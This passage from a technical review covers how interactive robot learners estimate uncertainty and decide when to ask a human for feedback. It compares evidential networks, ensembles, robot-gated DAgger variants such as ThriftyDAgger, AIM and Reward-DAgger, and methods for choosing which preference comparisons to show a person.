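where λ is now the weight of the part of the loss that discourages evidence. With p = 0.7 and λ = 0.1, the values are 8 and 4, whether the network has trained on a hundred answers or a million. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but the number of answers does not appear in the target. Wang and colleagues' printed loss belongs to this class, which is why its total evidence tends towards 1/λ. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on λ, although noise in the answers should not change when a programmer changes a setting.

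When Shen and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, adding training images raised accuracy but left the epistemic estimate almost unchanged. They conclude that an evidential network is better understood as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. It learns to give familiar inputs a high total and may give unfamiliar ones a low total. Smaller values of λ, which raise the target for familiar inputs, consistently improved this detection.

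Jürgens and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Their standard for epistemic uncertainty was how much an ordinary network's predictions would vary if it were trained on fresh samples of the same size. They measured this spread on a small artificial task by retraining a network 100 times. The evidential estimates differed from it considerably, especially where there were no training data, and depended on λ. They argue that λ sets a budget of uncertainty that the network distributes over its training examples, however many there are.

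Jürgens and colleagues criticise evidential networks but also supply much of their defence. They point out that many applications need only a ranking, such as which of two inputs is less familiar, and that this probably explains why evidential networks often perform well. A ranking may be enough to pick the most doubtful of a hundred recorded clips, but it is not enough for a robot to determine that it has asked about a move often enough and can stop. Research on evidential networks has continued, and *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites both critiques.

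Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this reading. Their arm had to distinguish the frequently used approach from the rarely visited space around the obstacle, and a detector of unfamiliar states can do that even if its confidence values have no exact meaning.

Shen and colleagues also propose a fix, which is to train several networks on different random subsets of the data and then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. On image benchmarks, this network was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and identifying its own mistakes, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as data accumulated. It runs as fast as any other evidential network, but the whole ensemble has to be trained first. A robot that retrains after every few answers would have to repeat that training each time.

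### Asking about gaps and contradictions

Celemin and Kober (2021), in *Uncertainties based queries for Interactive policy learning with evaluations and corrections*, measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately and let either one trigger a query. The person can respond by judging the robot's action or by taking over and showing a better one. Celemin and Kober later developed this into a fuller method called ICREATe.

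ICREATe's network has one shared layer followed by several branches. Most of the branches form an ensemble that chooses the action, and the variance of their outputs measures epistemic uncertainty. To keep the branches from agreeing by default, ICREATe suggests giving them different depths and widths, training them on different random batches and starting their outputs in different ranges.

The remaining branch predicts whether the policy will contradict the stored feedback in a given state. Suppose a person has steered left six times and right four times in one state. The policy learns to go left, which contradicts four of the ten corrections, so this branch should learn to output about 0.4. If the corrections were split evenly, it would output about 0.5. Wang and colleagues' arm would not ask about an even split, whereas ICREATe treats it as a reason to ask again.

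Asking again can settle a tie caused by a person's mistakes but not a tie between equally good actions, and the branch does not distinguish the two. Its output is also high when the policy hasn't finished learning, which the designers consider a useful side effect. If 40% of all answers are wrong, even a perfect policy will contradict about 40% of them, so the robot would never stop asking if the branch's threshold were below that level.

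The designers tested ICREATe with simulated teachers whose feedback was wrong 40% of the time. In CartPole, a standard task in which the program balances a pole on a moving cart, learners that never asked made almost no progress. ICREATe did better than versions of TAMER and of HG-DAgger, a form of DAgger in which the person decides when to intervene, and the same pattern appeared in three Atari games. Each test of ICREATe had two versions, one in which the teacher made no mistakes when answering a query about a contradiction, on the theory that being asked makes a distracted person pay attention, and one in which the teacher was as unreliable when answering queries as at other times. Real people's reliability when answering queries is probably somewhere between the two.

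Part of the improvement came from ICREATe recording an action as approved if the robot had been signalling doubt for about 1.3 seconds and the person did nothing. Without this rule, performance in CartPole was between 3% and 30% lower.

Fourteen people without a background in robotics or machine learning then used five versions of the method to train a program to play a skiing game, spending ten minutes on each. They rated the versions that asked about contradictions as the most useful and least demanding, and the version that never asked as the most demanding. They found being asked about both kinds of uncertainty slightly more irritating than being asked about contradictions alone. ICREATe also learned four tasks on a real KUKA arm, including how to intercept a moving object, which took about 20 minutes. A single expert did all the teaching in these robot trials, so they don't show how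 well the method handles an ordinary person's mistakes.

### Predicting failure in large pretrained policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Training several VLAs to measure their disagreement takes a lot of compute, so recent work tries to estimate uncertainty from a single model.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses a VLA called π0-FAST. Like a language model, π0-FAST outputs a sequence of tokens, which the robot converts into a short stretch of movement. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every alternative. INSIGHT records the entropy of these probabilities and how unlikely the chosen token was. It also treats the model's raw scores as evidence and uses them to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. π0-FAST was not trained to count evidence,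 so these two estimates may not measure what their names suggest. A small network with about 300,000 weights then takes the four numbers for every token in the sequence and predicts whether the robot needs help.

This second network needs labelled examples. Karli and colleagues had a robot arm carry out four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot, and an expert marked every step that did not contribute to the task. They also tried labels that took less work, which recorded only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

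In familiar conditions, the network trained on step labels classified 89% of steps correctly and found 78% of those that needed help. Judging from the published scores, never asking would have been correct on about 72% of steps. The network trained on whole attempts found only 19% of the steps that needed help. It rarely interrupted successful attempts, but its first alarm in failed ones came later, at about the eighth step instead of between the fifth and sixth.

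The researchers then moved the objects and introduced new ones, changes that are likely to make a robot need help. The share of needed requests that the step-trained network found dropped from 78% to 43%. The same approach transferred better to a simulator with different tasks and a differently trained VLA. A version trained on all the real-robot data correctly predicted the outcome of 82% of attempts there, compared with 94% for one trained in the simulator itself.

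Keller and colleagues use no failure labels. They attach a Gaussian process to a trained SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, without changing the policy. The Gaussian process compares the embedding of the current situation with embeddings from the training demonstrations. One version uses embeddings from the part of the network that processes images and language, and the other uses embeddings from the part that produces actions. On ten simulated household tasks, the researchers compared both versions with the disagreement between two separately trained policies.

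| | Two policies | Image-language version | Action version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing per round of training | 44 min | 1 min | 12 min |
| Time to score 500 starting situations | 39 min | 0.8 min | 8.9 min |
| Correlation with failure across tasks | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ranking failures within a task, normal conditions | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Ranking failures within a task, altered inputs | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

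The ranking scores are the probability that a failure receives a higher uncertainty than a success, so guessing would score 0.5. The single-policy versions match the ensemble with a fraction of the computation. The high correlation across tasks is less impressive, because counting the demonstrations the policy had seen of each task gave a correlation of 0.82, and the uncertainty estimates mainly reflected which tasks the policy had practised.

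Within a task and under normal conditions, no method did much better than guessing, partly because outcomes vary by chance. After ten rounds of further training, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting situation, which no score computed in advance can predict. The methods did much better when the researchers altered the robot's inputs, for example by blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction.

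Even then, unfamiliar inputs did not always lead to failure. Mild image noise raised the uncertainty of a separate detector that read only the wrist camera, but did not noticeably reduce success. In another case, the image-language version missed a 3 cm error in the reported position of the robot's hand, which a detector that read only the position data caught every time.

The estimates were useful for choosing new demonstrations. After 75 requests, the policy succeeded in 66% of attempts when the image-language version chose the demonstrations, 62% when two-policy disagreement did, and 55% when the choice was random. Part of the advantage came from avoiding repetition, since only about 46 of the random method's 75 requests were for demonstrations the policy did not already have. All of these results come from simulation with recorded demonstrations, and neither Keller and colleagues nor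 Karli and colleagues measured what happened when a person responded to a request.

### Checking the estimate

Designers should check an uncertainty estimate before they let a threshold depend on it. One check is whether the estimate is calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match what happens. The program sets aside some of the person's answers, groups them by predicted probability and counts the approvals in each group. Of 100 moves with a predicted approval probability near 0.8, the person should have approved about 80. The set-aside answers should come from randomly timed queries, because the robot's chosen queries come mostly from difficult states.

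This check uses part of the query budget. Chance alone typically shifts the result by four percentage points with 100 answers in a group, and by eight with 25. Setting aside 100 of the 300 answers in Wang and colleagues' smaller test would have removed a third of the training data. The check also compares predictions with the person's answers, not the truth. If the answers are right 70% of the time, a well-calibrated network should rarely predict more than 0.7, however good the move.

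A robot can be well calibrated on familiar states and still fail to notice unfamiliar ones. To test for this, designers can remove all answers about one region, such as the space around the obstacle, retrain the network and see whether its epistemic uncertainty rises there. They can also train it on 50, 100 and 200 answers and check that the uncertainty falls, as Shen and colleagues did with images. An ensemble whose members agree on wrong predictions should fail the first test, and a standard evidential network will probably fail the second.

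Conformal prediction turns such checks into a rule for setting the threshold. The program collects labelled examples and picks a threshold that would have missed no more than a chosen share of the cases that needed help. This limit is guaranteed for new cases only if they resemble the examples. Karli and colleagues set the limit at 20% and applied the method to the entropy of the VLA's output. In familiar conditions it missed 18% of the cases that needed help, but about two in three requests were unnecessary. The method limits missed cases but does not make a weak signal more informative. With new objects and positions, it missed 25%.

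An estimate that passes every check can still go out of date, because training changes both the policy and the states it reaches. In Keller and colleagues' experiments, one score based on the spread of a single policy's actions seemed to track how much training each task had received, but the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.21 after ten rounds of new demonstrations. The spread had been wide on tasks the policy had never practised, and this signal mostly disappeared once the policy had practised all of them.

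Retraining also changes a network's embeddings, so old distances no longer apply. Keller and colleagues therefore recompute the embeddings of all stored demonstrations and refit the Gaussian process after each round, which takes about a minute for the image-language version. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) updates its uncertainty estimate while the robot is working, using the actions an expert supplies when stepping in. A confident robot rarely asks for help, so the method also allows the expert to intervene occasionally without being asked. Otherwise, a robot that had become wrongly confident would receive no feedback to correct its estimate.

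## Deciding when to stop and ask

A gate is the rule that determines, at each moment, whether the robot continues or asks. It compares an estimate of uncertainty, risk or progress with a threshold. In a robot-gated system the program makes this decision, whereas a human-gated system relies on a person, who has to watch the whole time. This becomes impractical with several robots.

Most of the evidence on gates comes from interactive imitation learning, where the person intervenes instead of giving a rating. These gates have to prevent failures as well as collect useful data, because the person's corrections serve both purposes. While the person is in control, the program can compare their action with the one it would have taken. A button press or an EEG response comes after the move and provides only a rating, so some of these gates need changes before they can work with evaluative feedback.

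### What false alarms cost

An episode in Wang and colleagues' arm task lasts up to 80 steps. If the gate fires on 20% of steps, the robot asks 16 questions in a full-length episode, so a budget of 300 labels lasts about 19 full-length episodes. At 5%, the same budget lasts 75, but the robot might miss moves it needed to ask about.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a gate finds those moves. Sensitivity is the share of states needing help in which the gate fires, and specificity is the share of other states in which it lets the robot continue. Suppose 5% of states need help and the gate's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 need help, and the gate catches 45 of them. It also fires on 95 of the 950 steps that need no help, so only 45 of its 140 requests, or about 32%, are necessary. Most of the requests are false alarms because states that need no help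 are so much more common. Raising the specificity to about 95% would make half of the requests necessary.

An unnecessary request can still help a little, because answers about easy states give some protection against forgetting. But a designer can get such answers with less effort by having the robot occasionally ask at random.

### Doubt as a stand-in for danger

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let the robot act only if two conditions hold:

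(average proposed action − expert's action)² ≤ τ

variance of the proposed actions ≤ χ

An ensemble of policies proposes the robot's actions, and the variance among the proposals measures the robot's uncertainty. If either this variance or the difference between the robot's action and the expert's exceeds its fixed threshold, the robot executes the expert's action instead.

The second condition, a limit on the robot's uncertainty, makes up for a weakness of the first. Near a wall, a small departure from the expert's action can cause a crash, while in open space a large one does no harm. A single limit on the difference is therefore too loose near the wall and too strict elsewhere. The program isn't told where the walls are, but Menda and colleagues assume that experts keep away from danger. If so, states unlike those in the demonstrations are more likely to be dangerous, and the robot's uncertainty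 in those states can serve as a warning.

They tested this on a robot that had to balance a simulated pendulum upright. To compare the rules fairly, they set each threshold so that either rule alone would let the robot act in the same share of all possible states. Under the doubt rule, these states lay around those in the training data. Under the difference rule, some were scattered over regions where the robot and the expert happened to agree. In a harder simulated running task, the doubt rule alone also trained a better policy for the same loss of safety, and combining the two rules worked better still.

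However, the full method saves the expert little work, because the program needs the expert's action to calculate the difference. *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that the expert provides an action at every time step. Only the doubt rule can alert an expert who is busy elsewhere that the robot needs help, and somebody still has to choose its threshold.

### Adding risk and a budget

A robot can be in a difficult state without being uncertain. The last few centimetres of moving a fork towards someone's mouth leave little room for error, even if the robot has made the movement many times. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines novelty, measured by the disagreement of an ensemble, with an estimate of risk. A separate network learns the probability that the robot will reach its goal under its current policy, with later successes counting for less, and the risk is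 one minus this value. The robot asks if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The risk estimate is reliable only near states the network has trained on, so the robot relies on novelty elsewhere.

The person sets these thresholds indirectly, by choosing the share of steps on which they are willing to receive requests. If they choose 5% and the robot has visited 10,000 states, the program sets the novelty threshold so that 500 of those states exceed it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. Because either signal can trigger a request, the robot would ask on between 5% and 10% of steps if new states resembled the old ones.

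Ten people then supervised three simulated robots inserting pegs while also doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's performance on the concentration task by 58%. It also interrupted people less often and frustrated them less. This is some of the better evidence for robot-gated systems because real people did the supervising, although the study doesn't separate the effects of novelty and risk.

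### The case against uncertainty gates

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that uncertainty is the wrong signal for deciding when to ask for help. They give two examples from a traffic simulator. In the first, the car in front of an inexperienced policy suddenly turns right. The expert believes an intervention is necessary, but the ensemble's disagreement stays below the threshold and a safety violation follows. In the second, a more proficient policy drives correctly round a curve, but the gate triggers a request for help anyway.

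Disagreement among the ensemble's members is low in states the robot visits often, even if it acts wrongly there, because they have all learned much the same behaviour. The robot may therefore never ask about a mistake it makes repeatedly. Cai and colleagues add that a fixed threshold can keep triggering requests after the robot has mastered a situation, and that the uncertainty of dangerous states may fluctuate during training. The uncertainty estimate also covers only the current state, so it cannot be used to predict later mistakes. The designer must also train an ensemble and tune several settings for each task.

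AIM (adaptive intervention mechanism) uses an expert's interventions to learn when the robot should ask for help. The expert watches the first two episodes and steps in where necessary. The program then trains a network to give a score of −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to any robot action that differs from the expert's by more than a set limit. A second part of the training loss passes these scores back to earlier steps, so a state that tends to lead to a mistake gets a high score before the mistake happens. The robot asks when its intended action scores above a threshold, which the program chooses so that 5% of the states recorded under the robot's own control score higher.

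The researchers compared AIM with the two older gates in the traffic simulator and in a small four-room maze. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps involving the expert.

| | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: success rate afterwards | 60% | 58% | 82% |
| Driving: share of training steps from the expert | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| Maze: success rate afterwards | 38% | 42% | 63% |
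| Maze: share of training steps from the expert | 36% | 27% | 9% |

The expert succeeded in 84% of drives and 78% of mazes. In the maze, AIM needed only about 400 expert steps. In the driving task, it used nearly the whole allowance and asked about as often as ThriftyDAgger, so its higher success rate came from asking in better places. Removing the part of the loss that looks ahead cut success in driving to 57%, no better than the uncertainty gates. Looking ahead therefore seems to matter at least as much as learning from interventions.

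Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no user study and assumed a faultless expert. Their expert was a trained network that intervened whenever the robot's action differed from its own by more than the limit, and AIM learns to predict when this happens. Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings show that people step in later and less consistently. AIM's training labels also depend on the difference between the robot's action and the expert's. Menda and colleagues and Hoque and colleagues both consider this a poor measure of danger, because a large difference can be harmless in open space.

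Uncertainty gates have helped under more favourable conditions. For both the pendulum and Wang and colleagues' arm, unfamiliar states were also the dangerous ones. The arm had plenty of experience in the open stretch but little near the obstacle. Nothing in its workspace moved, so a familiar state could not suddenly become dangerous, as it can in traffic. In the peg-insertion study, the risk estimate covered situations that were familiar but difficult. These results suggest that the objection still applies, but mainly where the surroundings change quickly or the robot has practised a mistake.

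### Moving the threshold with the teacher's verdicts

Uncertainty can also be a useful signal if the program keeps checking where the threshold for asking should be. *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) does this by having the robot show its plan when it asks. A screen marks where the robot plans to pick up an object and put it down. The person can approve the plan or demonstrate a better one. If the plan would have been right for a different instruction, they can also relabel it with that instruction, which gives the robot an extra example. The approval or rejection is evaluative feedback, so this design is closer than the others to a robot that learns from ratings.

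Each human verdict shows whether a plan with a given level of uncertainty was good. The designer sets a target, such as asking about 90% of bad plans, and the program adjusts the uncertainty threshold for asking to meet it. But the program receives verdicts mostly on plans the robot was unsure about, so it learns little about bad plans the robot was confident in.

The program asks about a random 10% or 20% of plans, whatever their uncertainty. It then fits a curve that gives the probability of failure at each level of uncertainty, and uses the curve to guess the verdicts on plans it didn't ask about. Because uncertainty changes during training, the program also adjusts older uncertainty values to match the current level. The guesses are random, so it repeats the calculation several times and takes the median threshold.

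Luijkx and colleagues tested these steps on a network learning to recognize handwritten digits. With a target of 90%, the program asked about 89.9% of the images the network got wrong. Without the guessed verdicts, this fell to 62.8%, because the threshold depended too heavily on the uncertain cases. Without the adjustment of older values, the figure was 88.0%, with most of the shortfall early in training.

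To meet the target, the program also asked questions about roughly 45% of the images the network had got right, according to the published scores. With a target of 50%, it asked questions about only 19% of them. The 90% specificity in the earlier example is therefore optimistic for such a gate. With this gate's specificity of about 55%, and 5% of states needing help, only about 9% of requests would be necessary.

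The method also kept to its target on a real robot arm that inserted bolts into a model engine. By the later stages of the 150 demonstrations, most answers were approvals. An approval took the person 3.7 seconds on average and a demonstration 7.0 seconds, but the robot's movements, computing and resets brought the totals to about 37 and 40 seconds. Approvals therefore save little time unless the person can do something else while the robot moves. In simulated tasks, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than its competitors, but if every type of answer had counted as equal effort, it would have required the most effort on familiar objects.

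The threshold calculation assumes the verdicts are correct. Suppose that 5% of plans are bad and the person's verdicts are right 70% of the time. The program would receive a rejection for 32% of the plans it asked about at random, and only one rejection in nine would be justified. False rejections would occur at every level of uncertainty, so the program would have to ask about almost every plan to cover 90% of rejections. A system that reads verdicts from an EEG would have to correct for the noise rate before using this method.

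The person's idea of a good action can also change. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* describes a robot that wiped a whiteboard with an expert who switched from straight strokes to a zig-zag. Its method keeps the threshold fixed and updates the uncertainty instead, which has a similar effect. After the switch, the robot's uncertainty rose and triggered requests for a total of about 35 time steps of feedback. With an expert who kept to straight strokes, the uncertainty never crossed the threshold. EnsembleDAgger did not detect the change, since the members of an ensemble can still agree with each other on the action the person used to want.

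### Watching the task instead of the policy

A gate can also ignore the policy's uncertainty and check whether the task is getting done. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use a separate pretrained model that takes the camera images and the written instruction and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed rule then looks for two signs of trouble:

- Over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost continuously, by at least 0.05 in total. This happens when the robot drops an object.
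- Over the last 225 steps, progress shows no upward trend. This happens when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

The rule measures a trend by rank correlation, which is +1 if every value is higher than the one before, −1 if every value is lower, and close to 0 if there is no pattern. The first sign requires a correlation below −0.9, and the second requires one below 0.

The researchers first tested the gate on recorded attempts at four simulated tasks. They counted it as correct if it fired at any point in a failed attempt or never fired in a successful one. Its best balanced accuracy was at least 96% on every task. This score is for whole attempts, so it isn't comparable with the per-step specificity in the earlier example. The gate took longer to fire at higher accuracy, averaging about 20% of the time allowed for the task at a balanced accuracy of 80%, and 30% to 45% at 95%.

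Li and colleagues then chose one setting in simulation and used it unchanged on a real arm, with a person making corrections by remote control. They compared it with ThriftyDAgger and with Diff-DAgger, which treats the policy as more uncertain when its training loss on its proposed action is higher. Each method collected the same amount of correction data per round. The table gives success rates without human help, before training and after two rounds.

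| | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so chance typically shifts it by about ten percentage points, and any single row is weak evidence. Across the four tasks, the average rose from 49% to 64% with Reward-DAgger, compared with 53% and 55% with the other two gates. The researchers also saw both other gates fire often during attempts that were going well, especially in the early rounds. This supports half of Cai and colleagues' objection, with evidence from a real robot and a real person.

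A gate that monitors progress fires only after something has gone wrong. A robot may miss a grasp for several seconds before the gate fires, and in Wang and colleagues' task, the arm would already have hit the obstacle and ended the episode. Li and colleagues accept that their method is unsuitable where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse.

*UniIntervene* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning on a real robot. A network estimates V, the value of the situation that the current action will lead to. From its recent changes the program calculates a risk:

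R = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

Here ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, ε is the gain per step that the designer expects, and γ gives older steps less weight. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the value has not changed for ten steps. Ignoring γ, the sum is 0.2. The risk is 0.14 if V is stuck at 0.3, but only 0.02 if V is 0.9 and the task is nearly finished. The value often dips briefly when the gripper touches something, and summing over several steps keeps a single dip from triggering an intervention.

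When the risk is high enough, a recovery policy takes over and steers the robot towards a promising state that it reached after a similar earlier failure. Human interventions fell by 57%, leaving people in control for 14.6% of training steps across five tasks, while the success rate after training rose from 81% to 88%. A person still has to handle failures unlike any in the program's memory.

### When to hand control back

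Every intervention has a fixed cost, because the person has to look up, understand the situation and take hold of the controls. Hoque and colleagues express the total burden as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, L is the time lost in switching to the person and back, and I is the number of corrective actions in each intervention. Suppose that switching takes as long as 20 actions. Ten interventions of 5 actions each cost 250, while two interventions of 25 actions cost 90, although the person makes 50 corrections either way.

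If a robot used one risk threshold both to ask for help and to take back control, it would keep switching between the two when its risk was near the threshold. ThriftyDAgger therefore makes taking back control harder than asking for help. The robot asks when its risk is among the highest it has recorded, but takes back control only when the risk has fallen below its median and the action it would take is close to the person's.

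AIM checks only the second condition and returns control once the difference between the two actions is no larger than the average difference over the stored corrections. In the Reward-DAgger experiments, the person kept control until the end of the episode. This avoids repeated switching, but the person may spend much of the time on steps the robot could manage.

A program that receives only ratings can't compare its action with the person's. Wang and colleagues' arm never gives up control, so its equivalent decision is when to stop asking and return to full speed. They used one confidence threshold for both slowing down and speeding up. Two might work better, for instance slowing down below 0.4 and speeding up again only above 0.5, but they did not test this.

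### When the robot improves

An uncertainty threshold that works early in training can later be too high or too low. In Luijkx and colleagues' digit experiment, uncertainty fell quickly early in training, even on images the network still got wrong. A threshold based on older values was then too high, so the program missed errors. Cai and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the robot has mastered a situation but keeps asking because its uncertainty there remains above the threshold. Which problem occurs depends on whether uncertainty falls faster or more slowly than the number of mistakes.

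False alarms also make up a larger share of requests as the robot improves. In the earlier example, 5% of states needed help and the gate fired on 14% of steps. If the robot improves until only 1% of states need help, the same gate still fires on 10.8% of steps, and only 8% of its requests are necessary.

Recalculating the threshold from a budget, as ThriftyDAgger and AIM do, doesn't solve this. Both set the threshold so that a fixed share of past states, such as the riskiest 5%, lies above it, however good the robot has become. The request rate can still fall if the robot now visits easier states than those on record, but the rule controls how often the robot asks, whether or not it needs help. ASkDAgger can avoid the problem by letting the designer choose a minimum success rate. Once the robot reaches that rate unaided, the program makes only its random checks.

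A gate needs some evidence of what the robot can do unaided, which it can't get if it always steps in at the first sign of trouble. *UniIntervene++* therefore reserves stretches of training in which the robot must continue without automated help. The stretches get longer if the robot makes enough progress along a demonstrated path, without straying too far, several times in a row. They get shorter if it strays or becomes unsafe. Outside these stretches, a second learning program chooses among the robot's policy, a controller that steers back to the demonstrated path, and a scripted controller that plans the task from the positions of the objects. This program learns the value of each option during training and compares those values to decide both when help begins and when it ends.

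On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from zero to 88%. When the researchers replaced the learned choice with fixed probabilities, success fell from 88% to 75% on this task and from 85% to 80% on towel folding. They did not test the system without the unassisted stretches, so the separate effect of those stretches is unknown.

Across the study's five tasks, people controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 18.8% for the original UniIntervene. The robot still received help on 56% of steps, nearly all of it from the two automatic controllers. The 0.77% excludes the time a person spent standing by to take over and the work of preparing the scripted controller for each task. Without the scripted controller, the robot learned neither the ring task nor the towel task.

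## Choosing which comparisons to show a person

A gate decides when the robot should ask. If the person compares recorded clips, the program must also decide which two to show. A thousand clips make 499,500 possible pairs, far more than anyone could judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known version of the method, which used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task.

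### From two clips to a probability

To judge how useful an answer would be, the program first has to predict it. Nearly all work on preference comparisons uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and closely resembles the Elo ratings of chess players:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards that the reward model predicts for clips 1 and 2, summed over each clip's steps. Suppose the arm rises over the obstacle in clip 1, with a total of 3, and stops in front of it in clip 2, with a total of 1. The model then gives clip 1 a 0.88 probability of being preferred. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so two clips with equal totals get 0.5 each.

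Training adjusts the reward model so that the person's choices become more probable. The loss for one answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss is 0.13 if the person picks clip 1 and 2.1 if they pick clip 2, in which case training pushes the two clips' totals closer together.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, but the formula implies that mistakes disappear as the difference between the clips grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. This caps the probability at 0.95 and lowers it from 0.88 to 0.84 in the example.

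Their participants could also call two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. In training, the program counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare. A tie is useful because it indicates that the two totals should be close.

### Scoring the candidates

Scoring every pair takes too long, so programs usually score a random sample. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, scored them, and showed people the highest-scoring tenth.

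One such score is the entropy of the predicted answer. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, computes it from a single preference predictor. The entropy is highest when the two totals are equal. Like plain entropy for single moves, it doesn't distinguish between a model that lacks data and clips that really are equally good.

Measuring disagreement requires several reward models. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on a different resample of the answers, and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) counts votes instead. If a fraction p of the models prefers clip 1, the score is p(1 − p). With three models, this score is either 0 or 2/9, which is too coarse to rank the pairs.

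Votes also don't record how strongly each model favors a clip. Suppose half of the models give clip 1 a probability of 0.49 and the other half 0.51. The vote is evenly split, so the score is 0.25, the highest possible. It would also be 0.25 if the probabilities were 0.05 and 0.95. Mutual information is less than 0.001 bits in the first case and, as in the earlier example of single moves, 0.71 bits in the second.

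Programs usually ask for answers in batches, because retraining after every answer is slow. The ten highest-scoring pairs may all show the arm hesitating at the same spot, so the last nine answers would add little. *B-Pref* therefore includes schemes that shortlist pairs by disagreement or entropy, then pick pairs from the shortlist that differ from one another.

### Is it better than choosing at random?

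Christiano and colleagues compared their disagreement score with random selection on simulated robots and Atari games. They call the score a crude approximation and report that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance." The teacher in the robot tests was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so wrong answers to difficult questions can't explain the result.

Later results are mixed. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) tested choosing pairs by disagreement on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. This helped in some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which learns separate reward models from several teachers, chooses pairs at random by default because an entropy score gave only a modest gain.

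By contrast, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement throughout because it most reliably produced the best policies among the schemes considered. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that disagreement beat random selection on a simulated running task whether training began with 25, 50 or 100 randomly chosen comparisons, with the largest advantage at 50. The paper explains that 25 answers are probably too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward model without choosing further questions carefully.

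This suggests that active selection helps most in a middle range, which would explain some of the conflicting results. But this evidence comes from only one task, and the right range surely depends on the robot and the reward.

Random selection has a clear weakness when the decisive cases are rare. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), a paper on language models, constructs a problem in which a learner that samples its questions uniformly will very likely end up with a clearly inferior policy. If only one case in a thousand matters, 300 random questions have a 74% chance of missing all such cases. The first clips of the arm clearing the obstacle could easily be that rare.

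### Clips the robot has outgrown

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the weak results of active selection. The selection scores are designed to improve the reward model everywhere, but the robot only needs it to be accurate in the states its current policy reaches. A program that searches all the stored clips may ask about clumsy early attempts that the robot would no longer make, and the answers then improve the reward model for states that no longer matter.

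In one experiment, a simulated point had to cross a square to reach a goal. It was trained with PEBBLE, a widely used preference learner from 2021 that explores without any reward before its first query. Selecting clips at random or by disagreement often produced clips from regions the current policy no longer visited. Selecting them from the most recent attempts made learning faster.

To make this change, the designer only has to shrink the store from which the program draws its questions. Hu and colleagues also train the policy partly on recent experience, so that it practises where the person has just given feedback. On simulated walking tasks, results were worse when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the whole store than when all of them came from recent attempts.

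An independent test was less favourable. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing method, tested this one on six Meta-World tasks using its original settings. Its final success rate averaged 53%, the same as PEBBLE's. It did much better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). Recent clips therefore seem to be a good source of questions for some tasks but too narrow for others. A narrow source also leaves the reward model with little fresh data on older behaviour, which makes forgetting more likely.

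### When the person can't tell either

The pairs that are hardest for the model to predict may also be the hardest for a human teacher to judge, and the teacher may then guess or decline to answer.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast a person wants it to move. The robot starts with only a range for the person's ideal speed, 0 to 10 m/s. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s would split this range in half, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds. Asking about 2 and 8 m/s would also split the range at 5, assuming people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, and most people could answer confidently.

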